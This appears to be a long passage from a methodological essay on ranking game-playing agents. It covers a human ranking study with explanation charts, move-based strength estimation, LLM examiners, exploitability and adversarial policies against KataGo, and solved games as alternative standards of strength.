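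In *RoboCup 2D Soccer Simulation League*, Prokopenko (2017) ranked the top eight teams of 2016 by playing about 4,000 games per pair and rounding each pair's average score to whole goals. Gliders and HELIOS both finished with 17 points, and Gliders took first place with rounded goals of 18 to 1 against HELIOS's 17 to 1. Yet HELIOS outscored Gliders by an average of 0.4 goals to 0.3, which was rounded to a 0–0 draw. HELIOS also outscored the third-placed team, Oxsy, by 1.2 to 0.5, while Gliders trailed Oxsy by 0.7 to 0.8, but both results were rounded to 1–1. Without rounding, HELIOS has the better total goal difference, 15.4 to 14.6. A tournament with fewer games that put HELIOS first would therefore be scored as less accurate against this 112,000-game reference, although HELIOS may well have been the stronger team.

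## How well people and AI judges recover the order

An evaluator who ranks agents after watching a few games has much less evidence than a tournament provides. Some evaluators know only who won each game, some see only the moves, and some have both. An evaluator who knows the winners can produce a good ranking without understanding the play. The ten people in the study by Dodge and colleagues saw both the winners and the moves, as well as charts of how the agents scored their possible moves.

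### How the ranking study worked

The researchers used flyers to recruit six women and four men aged 20 to 68. Two had a background in computer science, and the others came from art, English, finance and engineering. Each person came to the lab alone, went through a tutorial, and had up to two hours to rank the six agents while thinking aloud. The agents had randomly assigned colour names, such as Orange and Vermilion, so participants could not infer the order from the names.

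The participants chose which two agents would play each game, then stepped through it move by move. The program showed how one of the two had scored all 36 squares at each of its turns. Participants could view these scores in three ways:

- Scores Through-Time has a column for each turn, with all 36 scores plotted by height and the chosen square in colour.
- Scores On-the-Board has 36 small charts arranged like the board, each tracking one square's score through the game.
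- Scores Best-to-Worst sorts each turn's scores from highest to lowest, so each turn forms one curve.

These charts can reveal, for example, that an agent gave an obvious defensive move a low score.

After each game, the participant filled in a form based on After-Action Review, a method the US Army devised in the 1970s for discussing training exercises. *After-Action Review for AI (AAR/AI)* (Dodge, Khanna and colleagues, 2021) had turned this team discussion into a series of questions for one person assessing an AI agent. In that version, the assessor says what should happen, watches three decisions, then explains what happened, why, and what the agent should change.

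In the ranking study, participants answered the questions once per game, without the one about what should happen, since each agent was supposed to win. They wrote down what had happened, anything good, bad or interesting, whether the charts helped explain the agent's choices, and what the agent should do differently. They also rated both agents from 1 (novice) to 5 (expert). They kept the forms, so they could use them as notes on earlier games.

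### What the ten people got right

The published table of errors contains enough information to work out every participant's full ranking.

| Participant | Order, best first | Exact placements | Displacement | Pairs in the wrong order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P1 | 1 2 5 3 6 4 | 2 | 6 | 3 |
| P2 | 1 2 5 4 3 6 | 4 | 4 | 3 |
| P3 | 1 3 2 5 4 6 | 2 | 4 | 2 |
| P4 | 1 2 3 4 5 6 | 6 | 0 | 0 |
| P5 | 1 3 5 2 4 6 | 2 | 6 | 3 |
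| P6 | 2 1 4 3 5 6 | 2 | 4 | 2 |
| P7 | 2 1 4 3 5 6 | 2 | 4 | 2 |
| P8 | 1 2 3 5 6 4 | 3 | 4 | 2 |
| P9 | 1 2 3 4 5 6 | 6 | 0 | 0 |
| P10 | 2 3 4 1 6 5 | 0 | 8 | 4 |

The paper lists displacements of 6, 4, 4, 0, 4, 4, 4, 4, 0 and 8. The fifth should be 6, because the errors listed for P5 add up to 6 and the paper's group averages are correct only with that figure.

The participants' average displacement was 4.0, compared with 11.7 for random orders. Seven of the ten had a displacement of 4 or less, which someone guessing would achieve only 3.3% of the time. Together, the participants put 129 of 150 pairs in the right order, for an average Kendall's tau of 0.72.

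Seven people placed the best agent correctly and seven the worst, but only three placed #3 correctly and three placed #4. One participant with a perfect ranking said "these middle guys are a little fussier". This is partly because people can only misplace the top agent by ranking it too low, while they can rank a middle agent too high or too low.

Dodge and colleagues interpret people's difficulty ordering agents #3 and #4 as a sign that closely matched agents require a better explanation. Those two agents did have the closest match in the tournament, but people reversed another pair more often.

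| Neighbours | Stronger agent's match score | Gap in total score | People who reversed them |
|---|---|---|---|
| #1 and #2 | 72.6% | 659 | 3 |
| #2 and #3 | 66.8% | 1,099 | 2 |
| #3 and #4 | 52.6% | 694.5 | 3 |
| #4 and #5 | 59.2% | 537.5 | 5 |
| #5 and #6 | 91.5% | 970.5 | 1 |

Five of the ten participants reversed #4 and #5, which have the smallest gap in total score. That would make sense if people judged each agent on its games against several opponents, which the total score also reflects. But with so few people, the difference between five reversals and three could easily be chance. The results fit the idea that small gaps are harder to see, but they don't show which kind of gap matters.

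### Watching many games or studying a few

The participants divided their two hours differently. Four watched many games quickly, with a median of 13 games and about three minutes per game. Their rankings had an average displacement of 2 and an average of 4.25 agents in exactly the right place, and included both perfect rankings. Five people watched fewer games, spent longer on each, and did worse, with an average displacement of 5.6 and two exact placements. The tenth person watched few games and spent little time on each.

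The obvious explanation is that watching more games protects better against upsets. P4 watched 34 games, and the lower-ranked agent won 24% of them. In one, the worst agent beat the best, which happened in only 2.5% of their games in the full tournament. P4 still ranked all six agents correctly, having also watched the best agent beat the worst in four other games.

Participant P10 saw the best agent in only one game, which it lost to #3, and the charts in that game showed #3's scores instead of the best agent's. P10 suspected that the agent "might have been smarter" and wished for one more game. P10 ranked the best agent third according to the paper's text, but fourth according to its table of errors.

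The comparison between the two groups is still weak evidence. The participants chose how to spend their time, and the researchers formed the groups afterwards. Of the 126 ways to split these nine people into groups of four and five, 6 favour the group of four by this much. If the approach made no difference, a gap this large would therefore appear about 5% of the time, before allowing for the other ways the researchers could have grouped them. People who watch quickly may also differ in other ways, such as how well they already understand this kind of game.

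Keeping track of the results also seems to have helped. After forming a provisional ranking, P9 drew a diagram for each agent listing its possible opponents and results so far. The diagrams showed which pairings were missing, so P9 watched a few more games and finished with a perfect ranking.

P8 wrote down only the winners. After seven games, P8 noticed that #6 had never won and thought this was because they hadn't watched it, although it had played in three of those games. P8 eventually ranked #6 above #4. A program that counted wins and losses would have distinguished an agent that kept losing from one that hadn't played.

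Participant P6 compared the agents' behaviour in a more controlled way, setting up a game for each agent against the same opponent and advancing all the games two moves at a time instead of finishing them one by one. This required switching between agents 357 times, but it let P6 compare their charts at the same stage of play. It also helped P6 abandon the mistaken theory that a steep Best-to-Worst curve indicated a good agent. P6's final ranking had two pairs of neighbouring agents swapped, which was about average for the study.

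### How much came from the explanations

All ten participants had the charts and filled in the review forms, so the study can't show how much either helped. Dodge and colleagues cite an earlier experiment in which people who used this kind of review found more faults in an AI, with fewer false alarms, than people who had the same explanations but no review. That is a reason to think the forms helped, though finding faults is a different task from ranking.

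Much of the participants' success could come from knowing who won. They ordered 86% of pairs correctly, only slightly more than the 84% expected from picking the winner of a single game as the stronger agent. Their average tau of 0.72 is also close to the 0.74 achieved by ranking agents by their wins in one game from each pair.

The win-counter in that comparison uses more games than most participants watched. One of the paper's statistical tests implies that the participants watched 111 games in all. P4 watched 34 of these, so the other nine averaged between eight and nine each. A win-counter with so few games would probably score below 0.74, so people may have learned something from the moves, the charts or a good choice of pairings.

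Participants gave mixed accounts of whether the charts helped. The four who watched many games ranked the agents best, but when the form asked what in the explanation had helped them, they often skipped the question or wrote "Nothing". The researchers noticed, however, that these participants seemed to look at the charts and move the cursor over them. P9 said the charts were why they ranked #3 above #4, because #3's decisions "made a lot of sense" in them. The match between those two agents was almost even, so a handful of results would have been little help in ranking them.

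A correct observation about an agent may also be useless for ranking it. P1 noticed from the charts that #3 kept giving low scores to obvious defensive moves, and ranked it one place too low. But all six agents descend from a network that defends poorly, so this weakness doesn't show where #3 belongs among them.

No single chart suited everyone. Some participants used one chart almost exclusively, others switched between charts, and nobody clearly favoured On-the-Board. An experiment that assigns one chart per group would therefore miss people who work best with two charts, but testing every combination would require many more participants.

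Researchers could separate the sources of information by giving one group only the results, a second group the moves and charts with the end of each game removed, and a third group everything. If the third group did no better than the first, the charts would have added nothing to the ranking. The second group's rankings would show how much people can learn from behaviour alone.

### Ratings after each game

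Dodge and colleagues also found that the expertise ratings participants gave after every game, averaged for each agent, followed the tournament order more closely than the final rankings did, with #1 rated highest and #6 lowest. They suggest that collecting judgments along the way might be better than asking for one ranking at the end.

Averaging may explain much of this advantage, however. The ratings in the comparison combine the judgments of many people, whose mistakes partly cancel out, while each final ranking comes from one person. Averaging the final rankings in the same way gives these places:

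| Agent | #1 | #2 | #3 | #4 | #5 | #6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average place given by the ten people | 1.5 | 2.0 | 3.2 | 4.3 | 4.3 | 5.7 |

This is the tournament's order with #4 and #5 tied, but only two individuals ranked all the agents correctly. A fairer test would turn each participant's ratings into a ranking and compare it with that participant's final answer.

Participants who rate agents just after a game don't have to remember it an hour later, but they have also just seen who won. If they almost automatically give the winner a higher rating, an agent's average rating is close to a count of its wins and, like that count, doesn't account for some agents having faced harder opponents.

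### Later studies with the same charts

The move-prediction experiment by Koujalgi and colleagues fixes two of these problems. They randomly assigned the 86 participants to eight groups, which covered every combination of the three charts, including no chart. Everyone watched the same games for the same length of time, so a lucky choice of games couldn't favour one group. The participants both predicted moves and ranked agents, but the paper reports only the predictions. The rankings would test more directly whether the charts help people order agents by strength.

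Another study suggests that people can understand an agent better without predicting its moves better. Hamid, Moussaoui and colleagues (2024), in *Improving User Mental Models of XAI Systems with an Inclusive Design Approach*, showed 69 people three games between two agents. About half used the original display with the three charts, and the rest used a version redesigned to suit a wider range of problem-solving styles. The redesign significantly improved people's descriptions of how the agents worked but not their predictions of the next move. Participants didn't rank the agents, so the study doesn't show which of the two abilities a good ranking requires.

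The researchers also discovered after the sessions that the amount of noise in one agent had unintentionally varied from game to game, so participants had in effect watched several agents under one name. The agent's creator thought the differences had little effect on its behaviour, but the researchers still discarded the answers to a question about its overall method. Anyone preparing a set of agents should guard against such variation.

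*The Impact of Explanations on AI Competency Prediction in VQA*, the study of systems that answer questions about pictures, included groups that saw no explanations. These groups' rankings also moved closer to the true order as they saw more examples, so people can evidently learn a good deal about which system is better just by watching them perform.

### Estimating strength from the moves

Computer programs offer a cleaner test of what behaviour reveals about strength, because researchers can withhold the results from them. *Policies of Multiple Skill Levels for Better Strength Estimation in Games* (Kuboki, Ogawa and colleagues, 2025) estimated the level of human Go and chess players from their moves. The Go players fell into 11 groups, from intermediate amateurs to the top rank on an online server, and the chess players into eight, each covering 200 rating points.

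The method describes a player's moves in three ways:

1. A neural network gives each move a strength score. Chen and colleagues had trained this network on human games so that stronger groups received higher average scores.
2. Models that imitate people at different levels estimate how likely a player of each level would be to choose the same move.
3. A very strong program estimates how much each move worsened the player's position.

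A further program learns to turn the averages of these measures into a rank. With more games to average, it becomes much more accurate.

| Games | Go, correct group | Chess, correct group |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 37.5% | 32.2% |
| 5 | 64.8% | 58.7% |
| 10 | 79.6% | 74.3% |
| 20 | 91.7% | 86.2% |

Guessing would be right about 9% of the time in Go and 12.5% in chess. With a single game, the estimate was within one group of the truth 82.8% of the time in Go and 78.8% in chess. With 20 games, the earlier method by Chen and colleagues, which uses only the first measure, reached 83.8% in Go and 79.5% in chess.

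The size of a player's mistakes, perhaps the most obvious sign of strength, added very little. Removing this third measure left the 20-game accuracy in Go almost unchanged, at 91.9%, while removing the imitation models reduced it to 86.4%. The imitation models can help even when they play much worse than the players they are used to judge. A model of a slightly weaker player predicts the moves of players at the two highest Go ranks about equally well, but a model of a much weaker player predicts the top player's moves less well than the other's, which makes it possible to tell the two apart.

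For comparison, 20 chess results without the moves, against opponents of known and similar strength, would give a score with a standard error of 11 percentage points, or about 78 rating points, ignoring draws. A rating estimated from that score would fall within 100 points (half the width of one group) of the true rating about 80% of the time. By this rough calculation, the moves were somewhat more informative than the results, but they didn't reduce the number of games needed to one or two.

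The test was also easier than ranking individual agents. Kuboki and colleagues drew the games for each estimate at random from everyone in a group, so the 20 games could come from 20 different people, whose individual quirks would average out. Twenty games by one agent would all share that agent's style, and an unusual style could skew the program's estimate in the same direction every time.

An earlier attempt, *Evaluating Go Game Records for Prediction of Player Attributes* (2015), used simpler features of the moves, mainly the local patterns of stones that players created. Its typical error was about 2.7 ranks across 26 ranks, from near-beginner to strong amateur, which is small enough to tell a beginner from an expert but too large to separate players of adjacent ranks.

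### Clock times and unfamiliar players

A player's behaviour includes the time they take as well as their moves. In *Chess Rating Estimation from Moves and Clock Times Using a CNN-LSTM*, Omori and Tadepalli (2024) used a collection of 1.2 million games from the website Lichess to train a neural network that estimates both players' ratings after every move. Its mean error was 239 points when it used the board positions and 182 when it also had the clock times, compared with 346 for always guessing the average rating.

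In the fastest games, where each player has less than half a minute, the network without clock times had an error of 269 points, worse than the 250 points from guessing the average. Adding clock times cut the error to 186. Players have so little time in these games that their moves are presumably a poor guide to how well they can play.

An error of 182 points would be a serious problem in the running example, where neighbouring agents are only 95 to 205 points apart. A network trained on people would probably do even worse with programs. A program's time per move depends on the computer and the settings, so a pattern learned from human clock times may be unrelated to the program's strength.

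The network was also inaccurate for players unlike most in its training data. In one fast game, it estimated ratings of 1,459 and 1,460 for players rated 2,922 and 3,163. Both estimates are close to the average of all players and show almost no difference between the two. An AI agent whose play resembles nobody in the training data could cause the same failure.

Strength estimators of this kind still depend on game results, because the researchers trained and tested them using ratings and ranks based on those results. A full record of the moves also often shows who was winning, even if the program never receives the result. Testing whether a program recognises good play, and not just a winning position, would require stopping each game while it was still even.

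### Using both moves and results

A rating system can combine the two kinds of evidence. Zhou, Fu and Yang (2026), in *Accelerating Skill Assessment in Chess*, start with an ordinary Elo rating and add a correction for the quality of the moves. A chess engine measures how much each move worsened the position, and the system compares this with the loss expected from a player of that rating. It adds up the evidence from both players' moves. Whenever the total crosses a fixed threshold, the system records a small bonus or penalty. After each game, it updates the correction:

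new correction = λ × old correction + bonuses and penalties from this game

Here λ is between 0 and 1, so evidence counts for less as it ages. If one game can contribute at most c points, the correction cannot exceed c/(1 − λ). With c = 5 and λ = 0.8, the limit is 25 points. Two players more than 50 Elo points apart would then always keep their order, however the engine evaluated their moves.

In tests on online chess games, the combined rating responded faster than Elo when a player's skill changed. This is useful for people, who improve or get out of practice. Agents in a round robin don't change, so the combined rating would help only if it produced an accurate order from fewer games, which would need a separate test. The correction could also introduce an error that more games wouldn't remove. An agent that wins by setting traps may choose moves that the engine rates as slightly inferior,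 and it would lose rating points for them however often the traps worked.

### AI models as examiners

Researchers can also use language models to evaluate other agents. In the simplest setup, a model reads two answers or two records of play and chooses the better one. This choice is a judgement about behaviour, even if the researchers later count it as a win. In another, models set tests for one another and a computer checks the answers.

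Gould, Mlodozeniec and Brown (2025), in *SKATE, a Scalable Tournament Eval*, chose the second arrangement because AI judges have biases. In each of up to 50 rounds, every model writes a short piece of code and asks what the code will output. The model also supplies nine wrong answers, and running the code gives the right one. All the models then answer every question, including their own. The instructions encourage them to write questions that they can answer but their rivals can't, and a filter rejects questions too similar to the same model's earlier ones.

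Models sometimes change their answer when the options are reordered, so each model answers the same question repeatedly, with the correct answer and three of the wrong ones shuffled, until the standard error of its accuracy falls to five percentage points. For every pair of models, the more accurate one wins the question, and a difference of less than five points is a draw. The researchers turn these results into ratings with TrueSkill, which estimates each player's strength and the uncertainty of that estimate.

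The main experiment tested whether weaker models could tell stronger ones apart. Four models (GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 Flash, Claude 3 Haiku and Claude 3.5 Haiku) wrote questions for one another. Two stronger models, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Claude Sonnet 4, then answered the same questions. The questions clearly separated the two stronger models, and the order of the original four remained stable. When the stronger models also wrote questions, the ranking stayed much the same.

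This result is encouraging for anyone who needs to rank agents more capable than the available examiners. However, the weaker models only had to write questions of suitable difficulty, and the computer marked the answers. The result doesn't show that a weak model could watch two strong agents play and tell which was better. It also rests on one pair of stronger models, and Sonnet 4 was far ahead of all the others.

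The choice of examiners can affect the ranking, much as the choice of opponents does in a round robin. Gould and colleagues report that models can write questions that favour themselves. When they kept only questions that the model that wrote them answered correctly more than 55% of the time, four of the six models performed best, relative to their rivals, on their own questions. But this filter selects questions on which the author model did well, so it would produce some apparent favouritism even if models had no advantage on their own questions. A stricter check would select questions using one set of the author model's answers and measure its advantage with a new set. An organiser can avoid the problem by leaving each model's own questions out of its score.

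The questions also measure a narrow range of abilities. A model that can run code would answer all of them easily, and if every examiner shares a blind spot, none of them will write a question that exposes it. Individual questions can contradict the overall order. Gemini 2.0 Flash ranked below Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but it answered one question correctly every time, while Sonnet always got it wrong.

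When a computer can't check the answers, researchers may have to rely on an AI judge's opinion. A judge that compares agents two at a time can produce a cycle, in which it prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A. *Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge* examined such cycles, which can't occur when a person submits a single ranking.

Researchers can therefore check an AI judge's consistency before comparing it with any reference ranking. For six agents, they can collect the judge's 15 verdicts, ideally showing it each pair in both orders, and count the cycles. A count close to five, the average for random verdicts, would be a reason to distrust the judge's ranking. A count of zero would be much weaker evidence in its favour, because a judge that always preferred the agent with the longer explanations would also produce no cycles.

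## Whether beating the other agents is the strength that matters

Researchers who score human or AI judges against a tournament count every disagreement as the judge's mistake. That is fair if the judges were trying to predict the tournament. If their task was to find the "best" agent, the tournament is only one measure of strength, and other measures sometimes rank a different agent first.

### A random opponent

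Dodge and colleagues also tested each of their six agents in 1,000 games against a player that picks squares at random. The table shows those results beside the agents' results against #6, the weakest agent in the tournament.

| Agent | Tournament wins | Won against random player | Won against #6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| #1 | 4,470 | 98.2% | 97.5% |
| #2 | 3,811 | 94.2% | 96.4% |
| #3 | 2,712 | 92.9% | 77.8% |
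| #4 | 2,017 | 73.0% | 85.8% |
| #5 | 1,474 | 81.4% | 90.9% |
| #6 | 503 | 48.0% | – |

Agent #5 beat the random player more often than agent #4 did, even though #4 ranked higher in the tournament. The gap of 8.4 percentage points is about 4.5 standard errors, so it is very unlikely to be due to luck. Seven random players in the pool would have been enough to give #5 more total wins than #4.

One possible reason is that a random player makes threats only by accident. An agent that attacks well but rarely blocks would do better against it than against opponents that are trying to win. Someone would have to go through the games to find out whether #5 is such an agent.

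The order changes again with a different weak opponent. Agent #6 and the random player are about evenly matched, since the 48% score in their games is within the margin of error of an even score. But #3 won 93% of its games against the random player and only 78% against #6, while #5 won 81% against the random player and 91% against #6. #3 would rank last of the five if only results against #6 counted.

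Testing against a fixed opponent requires only one match per new agent, and an agent's score doesn't change when other agents join or leave. However, strong agents all score close to 100%. Agent #2 finished far ahead of #3 in the tournament, but their scores against the random player differ by only 1.3 points, a gap that luck could easily produce. *Modular Discovery of General Game-Playing Algorithms with Large Language Models* (2026) raises the more serious objection that an agent can score well by exploiting a fixed opponent's particular flaws while having major flaws of its own.

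### Human opponents

If people will eventually play against the agents, human players are an obvious second standard for judging strength. The StarCraft study by Kim and colleagues, the source of the IceBot14 example, mainly compared agents with human players. StarCraft is a war game in which players gather resources, build armies and see only the parts of the map near their own units.

The researchers took the top three bots from each AIIDE competition from 2011 to 2015, plus the bots that finished fourth to sixth in 2015, for 18 in all. They recruited 45 human players, 15 each at novice, medium and expert level. Each person played one match against each of six bots, for a total of 270 matches, and every bot played five people from each group.

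After each match, the player scored the bot from 1 to 5 on seven criteria:

- human likeness
- decision making in combat
- production of units
- operation, meaning the management of the economy and army as a whole
- build order, the sequence of early construction
- micro control, the handling of units in battle
- overall performance

For comparison, the researchers ran the 9,450-game round robin described earlier. It included only 15 of the bots, because the three from 2011 relied on an outdated software interface.

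The round-robin ranking and the human players' ranking were almost unrelated, with a Spearman correlation of 0.018. The Pearson correlation between a bot's win rate and its score for overall performance was 0.053. Tscmoo15, which won the round robin, also did well with the human players, but they ranked ZZZKBot15 in the middle and Overkill15 at the bottom, although both had been successful against other bots. They gave high scores to the Skynet bots, which did very poorly against other bots. Newer bots won more games in the tournament, but the human players scored the 2013 bots highest for overall performance (2.9 on average) and the 2014 bots lowest (2.1).

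Kim and colleagues have too little data to establish their conclusion that human evaluation is independent of the win rate. With only 15 bots, the 95% interval for the correlation runs from about −0.5 to 0.5, which rules out close agreement but not a moderate relationship. Each bot's average score also came from just 15 people who had played it once, which makes the scores noisy, and such noise pulls a correlation towards zero.

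The disagreement could mean that people misjudged the bots. Their scores for human likeness, decision making, operation and overall performance were closely correlated (0.89 to 0.94), so they may have formed one general impression of each bot and rewarded humanlike play. The experts won 89 of their 90 matches, so they almost never saw a bot win, and the researchers noticed that they tended to judge a bot's potential instead of the result.

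It could also mean that the tournament measured something else. Developers design their bots to beat the best bots of the previous year, and a weakness that all bots share does a bot little harm in such a contest. The experts complained that bots scouted the enemy but then kept to their original plan, fought on bad terrain, and gave up important positions to avoid small losses. A person can exploit these habits, but another bot that shares them may not. The medium and expert groups agreed fairly well on human likeness, decision making and operation, with correlations of at least 0.7, so the scores weren't pure noise.

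The results of the matches against people are better evidence than the scores, because they don't depend on anyone's impression. The bots won only 33 of the 270 matches, 25 of them against novices, seven against medium players and one against an expert. The 2015 bots won 15 of their 90 matches (17%), while the older bots won 18 of their 180 (10%). A difference this large would arise by luck about one time in ten, so it only weakly suggests that the newer bots were also harder for people to beat, even though people didn't rate them more highly.

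The 18 bots had 33 wins in total, far too few to rank them individually. Novices would be the best opponents for a larger test, because their matches were the least one-sided. Even so, it would take about 120 games per bot to reliably distinguish one that beats novices 20% of the time from one that beats them 36% of the time.

Kim and colleagues recommend that competitions give higher ranks to the bots people prefer. This makes sense for a games company that wants enjoyable opponents, but preference doesn't measure strength. Researchers who use people as a second standard should decide whether to use people's opinions of the bots or the results of games between people and the bots.

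When agents are much stronger than people, a handicap can keep games between them informative. In 2026 Shin Jinseo, the world's strongest professional Go player, played an official match against the program KataGo. According to Go Magic's *Shin Jinseo vs KataGo* (2026), he received a two-stone handicap and a time advantage meant to give both sides a roughly equal chance. He won two of the three games. Researchers could rank Go programs by the handicap at which a given professional wins half the time, though few professionals would have time to play enough games.

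### The worst-case opponent

An agent's best response is the opponent that does better against it than any other could. Exploitability measures how much that opponent gains:

exploitability of A = average result of the best response against A − the result that perfect play would guarantee that opponent

An agent with an exploitability of zero has no weakness for an opponent to use, but it doesn't necessarily win tournaments. Suppose three agents play rock-paper-scissors. One always plays rock, one always plays scissors, and one picks each move at random with equal probability. The random agent has an exploitability of zero because no opponent can beat it on average. The rock player still finishes first, because it always beats the scissors player and on average breaks even with the random agent. Yet an opponent that knows the rock player's habit can beat it every time by playing paper.

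Poker researchers found the same problem in real competitions. Lisý and Bowling (2016), in *Equilibrium Approximation Quality of Current No-Limit Poker Bots*, tested programs that play two-player no-limit Texas hold'em, in which players may bet any amount up to all their chips. The game is too large for an exact best response, so they used an approximation called local best response. It needs access to the strategy of the program under test and works as follows:

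1. Treat all the private hands the opponent might hold as equally likely.
2. After each action by the opponent, update the probabilities using its known strategy.
3. For each possible action, calculate the expected winnings on the assumption that nobody bets again afterwards.
4. Take the most profitable action, or fold if none is profitable.

Because this method plays by the normal rules, the true worst-case opponent must win at least as much as it does.

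The top three programs in the 2016 Annual Computer Poker Competition finished within 24 thousandths of a big blind per hand of one another. (The big blind is the larger of two forced bets.) Lisý and Bowling tested the second- and third-placed programs and two older ones, and all four lost more than 3,180 thousandths per hand to the local best response, while a program that folded every hand would lose only 750.

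Slumbot had beaten Act1 in the competition, but in this test it lost at least 4,020 thousandths per hand, while Act1 lost at least 3,302. Because both figures are minimums, Act1 could still be the more exploitable of the two. A program can also do well against this method and still have a weakness. With only a few bet sizes allowed, the method lost 536 thousandths per hand to one program, although an exact best response would have won 90.

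*DeepStack* (2017), a paper on a later poker program, describes two strategies that tied in direct play but had vastly different exploitability. It also cites research on limit hold'em, a version with fixed bet sizes in which exploitability can be calculated exactly. Researchers there saw no relationship between exploitability and results in direct play.

Newer agents have the same problem as the old poker programs. *NashDreamer* (Holeček and Lisý, 2026) compared five ways of training agents, with about 20 million games for each pair of methods. In a small version of Battleship, one method beat all four others, winning between 56.7% and 67.8% of the games. Yet its agents were the second most exploitable of the five, with a score of 1.169, while agents trained by a method that lost to all the others scored 1.022. In Goofspiel, a card game in which players bid for prizes, two methods were nearly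 even head to head (49.7% to 50.3%), but one was about twice as exploitable as the other. The researchers had to estimate exploitability with a limited search in these games, so the exact figures are uncertain. They treat their head-to-head tables as evidence "about pool performance alone".

In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained programs, called adversaries, solely to beat a fixed copy of the Go program KataGo. With less than 14% of the computing power used to train KataGo, they produced adversaries that won more than 97% of games against it at superhuman settings. The most successful one lures KataGo into forming a large ring of stones, then captures the whole ring.

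The adversaries otherwise play poorly and lose to human amateurs. This creates a cycle in which KataGo beats professionals, who beat amateurs, who beat the adversaries, which beat KataGo. An adversary would finish near the top of a pool of mostly KataGo copies and near the bottom of a pool of amateurs. A pool without an adversary would not reveal KataGo's weakness.

Later attempts to repair the weakness have had limited success. Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested three defences. The first came from KataGo's developer, who had added positions from the attack to the program's training. The resulting version never lost to the original adversary, but after further training against this version, the adversary won 92% of games. The second defence was nine rounds of training in which KataGo and an adversary took turns learning to beat each other.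 A new adversary still won 81% of games against the final version at a moderate search setting, and training that adversary took less than 5% of the computing power used to train the final version. The third defence replaced KataGo's type of neural network with a vision transformer, but the weakness remained.

The defences did make attacks harder when KataGo searched more deeply. After the nine rounds, the last adversary won only 42% of games at the deepest setting tested. *ResTNet* (2024) reports that a network combining the two designs significantly reduced an existing adversary's average success rate from 70.44%. That is encouraging, but the first defence had also stopped the existing adversary, then failed against a new one that Tseng and colleagues trained.

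How much the worst case matters depends on who the agent will face. If opponents can study a copy of the agent or play it thousands of times, its tournament rank is a poor guide to how well it will do. If it will only meet opponents like those in the pool, a weakness that none of them can find won't affect its results. An exploitability estimate also depends on the budget for training the adversary, since a larger budget may produce a better one.

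### Perfect play

In some games researchers can compare an agent's moves with perfect play, which doesn't depend on any pool. *Misère Connect Four is Solved* (2024) sets out three kinds of solution:

- An ultra-weak solution proves who wins, or that the game is a draw, if both sides play perfectly from the start.
- A weak solution also gives one player a method for achieving that result against any opponent.
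- A strong solution gives perfect play for both sides from every legal position.

In *Solving Strong and Weak 4-in-a-Row*, Uiterwijk used a computer solver to prove that the first player can force a win on boards of 4 by 9 (the size in the running example), 4 by 10 and 4 by 11. Earlier research had shown that boards from 4 by 4 to 4 by 8 are draws, so 4 by 9 is the smallest board of this width that isn't a draw.

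A researcher could use this to count mistakes. A move is an error if it turns a winning position into a drawn or lost one, or a drawn position into a lost one. On the 9 by 4 board, a first player who fails to win must have made at least one error. The second player starts in a lost position and can't make an error until the first player does, so a fair comparison has to divide each agent's errors by its opportunities to make one. The researcher would also need a strong solution, or a solver that can handle each position that comes up, because imperfect agents soon reach positions that a weak solution doesn't cover.

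This standard treats all losing moves as equal, and all drawing moves as equal, even though some give the opponent a much harder problem than others. A perfect draughts player that always chose the quietest drawing move might finish a tournament behind a flawed player that beats weak opponents more often.

For the same reason, a worst-case test would be only partly useful in the running example. A perfect player who moves first beats everyone, so all six agents would score zero when moving second. Their scores could differ only in the games where they move first.

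Perfect play is also unavailable for most games that researchers care about. Of Game Arena's ten games, Plomecka and colleagues list only draughts and Four in a Row as solved. Researchers have solved Dots and Boxes on some small boards, and chess only for endgames with up to seven pieces. No-limit poker is unsolved. Solving limit hold'em, a far smaller game, took more than 900 years of processor time, and the solution fills 11 terabytes.

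Where no solution exists, researchers can use a strong engine to evaluate each move. This works well in chess but can fail in Go. KataGo often doesn't detect that a ring of stones is in danger until too late, so it would miss the kind of blunder that loses to the adversary. Checking with a second engine may not help, because the same attack also beat other superhuman programs. The engine should at least not be a member of the pool or closely related to one, since it would tend to rate moves like its own highly.

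### How the agents were made

Researchers could also judge the agents' strength by how they built them. An agent that is a damaged copy of another should presumably be weaker, even if it ranks higher in the tournament.

In the running example, this standard agrees with the tournament. The undamaged agent finished first, the two with noise of 0.1 came next, and the three with noise of 1 came last. The noise levels predict the order of 11 of the 15 pairs, and all 11 finished in that order. The agreement is less impressive than it looks, because Dodge and colleagues picked the mutants for their even spread, and the 19 they left out might have fitted the pattern less well.

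In each of the remaining four pairs, the two agents have the same amount of noise, so ranking by noise would tie them, but their tournament results differed greatly. The best of the three agents with noise of 1 won four times as many games as the worst. The same amount of noise can do more damage in one layer than in another, for example because the original weights there are smaller. Measuring the noise relative to the size of the weights would correct for that difference, but it wouldn't show how much each layer matters to the agent's play.

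Building agents to differ in strength gives a more certain order when they all have the same kind of handicap in different amounts. A researcher could make copies of one agent that play a random move 5%, 10% or 20% of the time, or limit how many moves ahead each copy can search. In the self-play matches described earlier, the copy of Fritz that searched one move deeper clearly won. But this only works if the original agent plays well enough for a handicap to weaken it. Agent #6 did no better than a random player, so adding random moves might not make it any worse.

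These standards support parts of the tournament order. Under both the random opponent and the noise levels, #1 ranks first, and #2 and #3 rank above the other three mutants. #6 also ranks last under the random opponent. The order of #4 and #5 depends on the standard used.

### Naming the quantity and reporting it

Strength relative to a stated pool is still a legitimate thing to measure. League tables and chess ratings are relative too, and people find them useful. If someone has to choose one of six agents and expects it to face opponents like the other five, the round robin measures exactly what they need to know. The alternatives are conditional as well. Results against a random opponent depend on that opponent's peculiarities, human results depend on which people took part, exploitability estimates depend on the attacker's budget, and engine analysis depends on the engine.

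The reply holds as long as researchers say what they measured. Plomecka and colleagues do this by describing their ratings as "conditional on the model pool, game set, filtering policy, and observed episodes". It fails when researchers measure wins against five particular opponents and call the result "strength" or "the true rank".

Specifying the property being ranked matters even more when people or AI judges have to reproduce the ranking. Dodge and colleagues note that people always rank agents by some property, such as "winningness" or fairness. Asking "Which agent would win the most games against the other five?" instead of which was "best" would have matched the answer key.

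A study that uses a round robin as ground truth should report at least the following:

1. **The pool.** Give each agent's exact version, where it came from, how the researchers selected it and which candidates they left out.
2. **The rules.** State how many games each agent started, how the games were varied, the time limits, and how draws, crashes and illegal moves counted.
3. **The win matrix.** Publish wins, draws and losses for every pair, so that readers can apply a different scoring rule or remove an agent.
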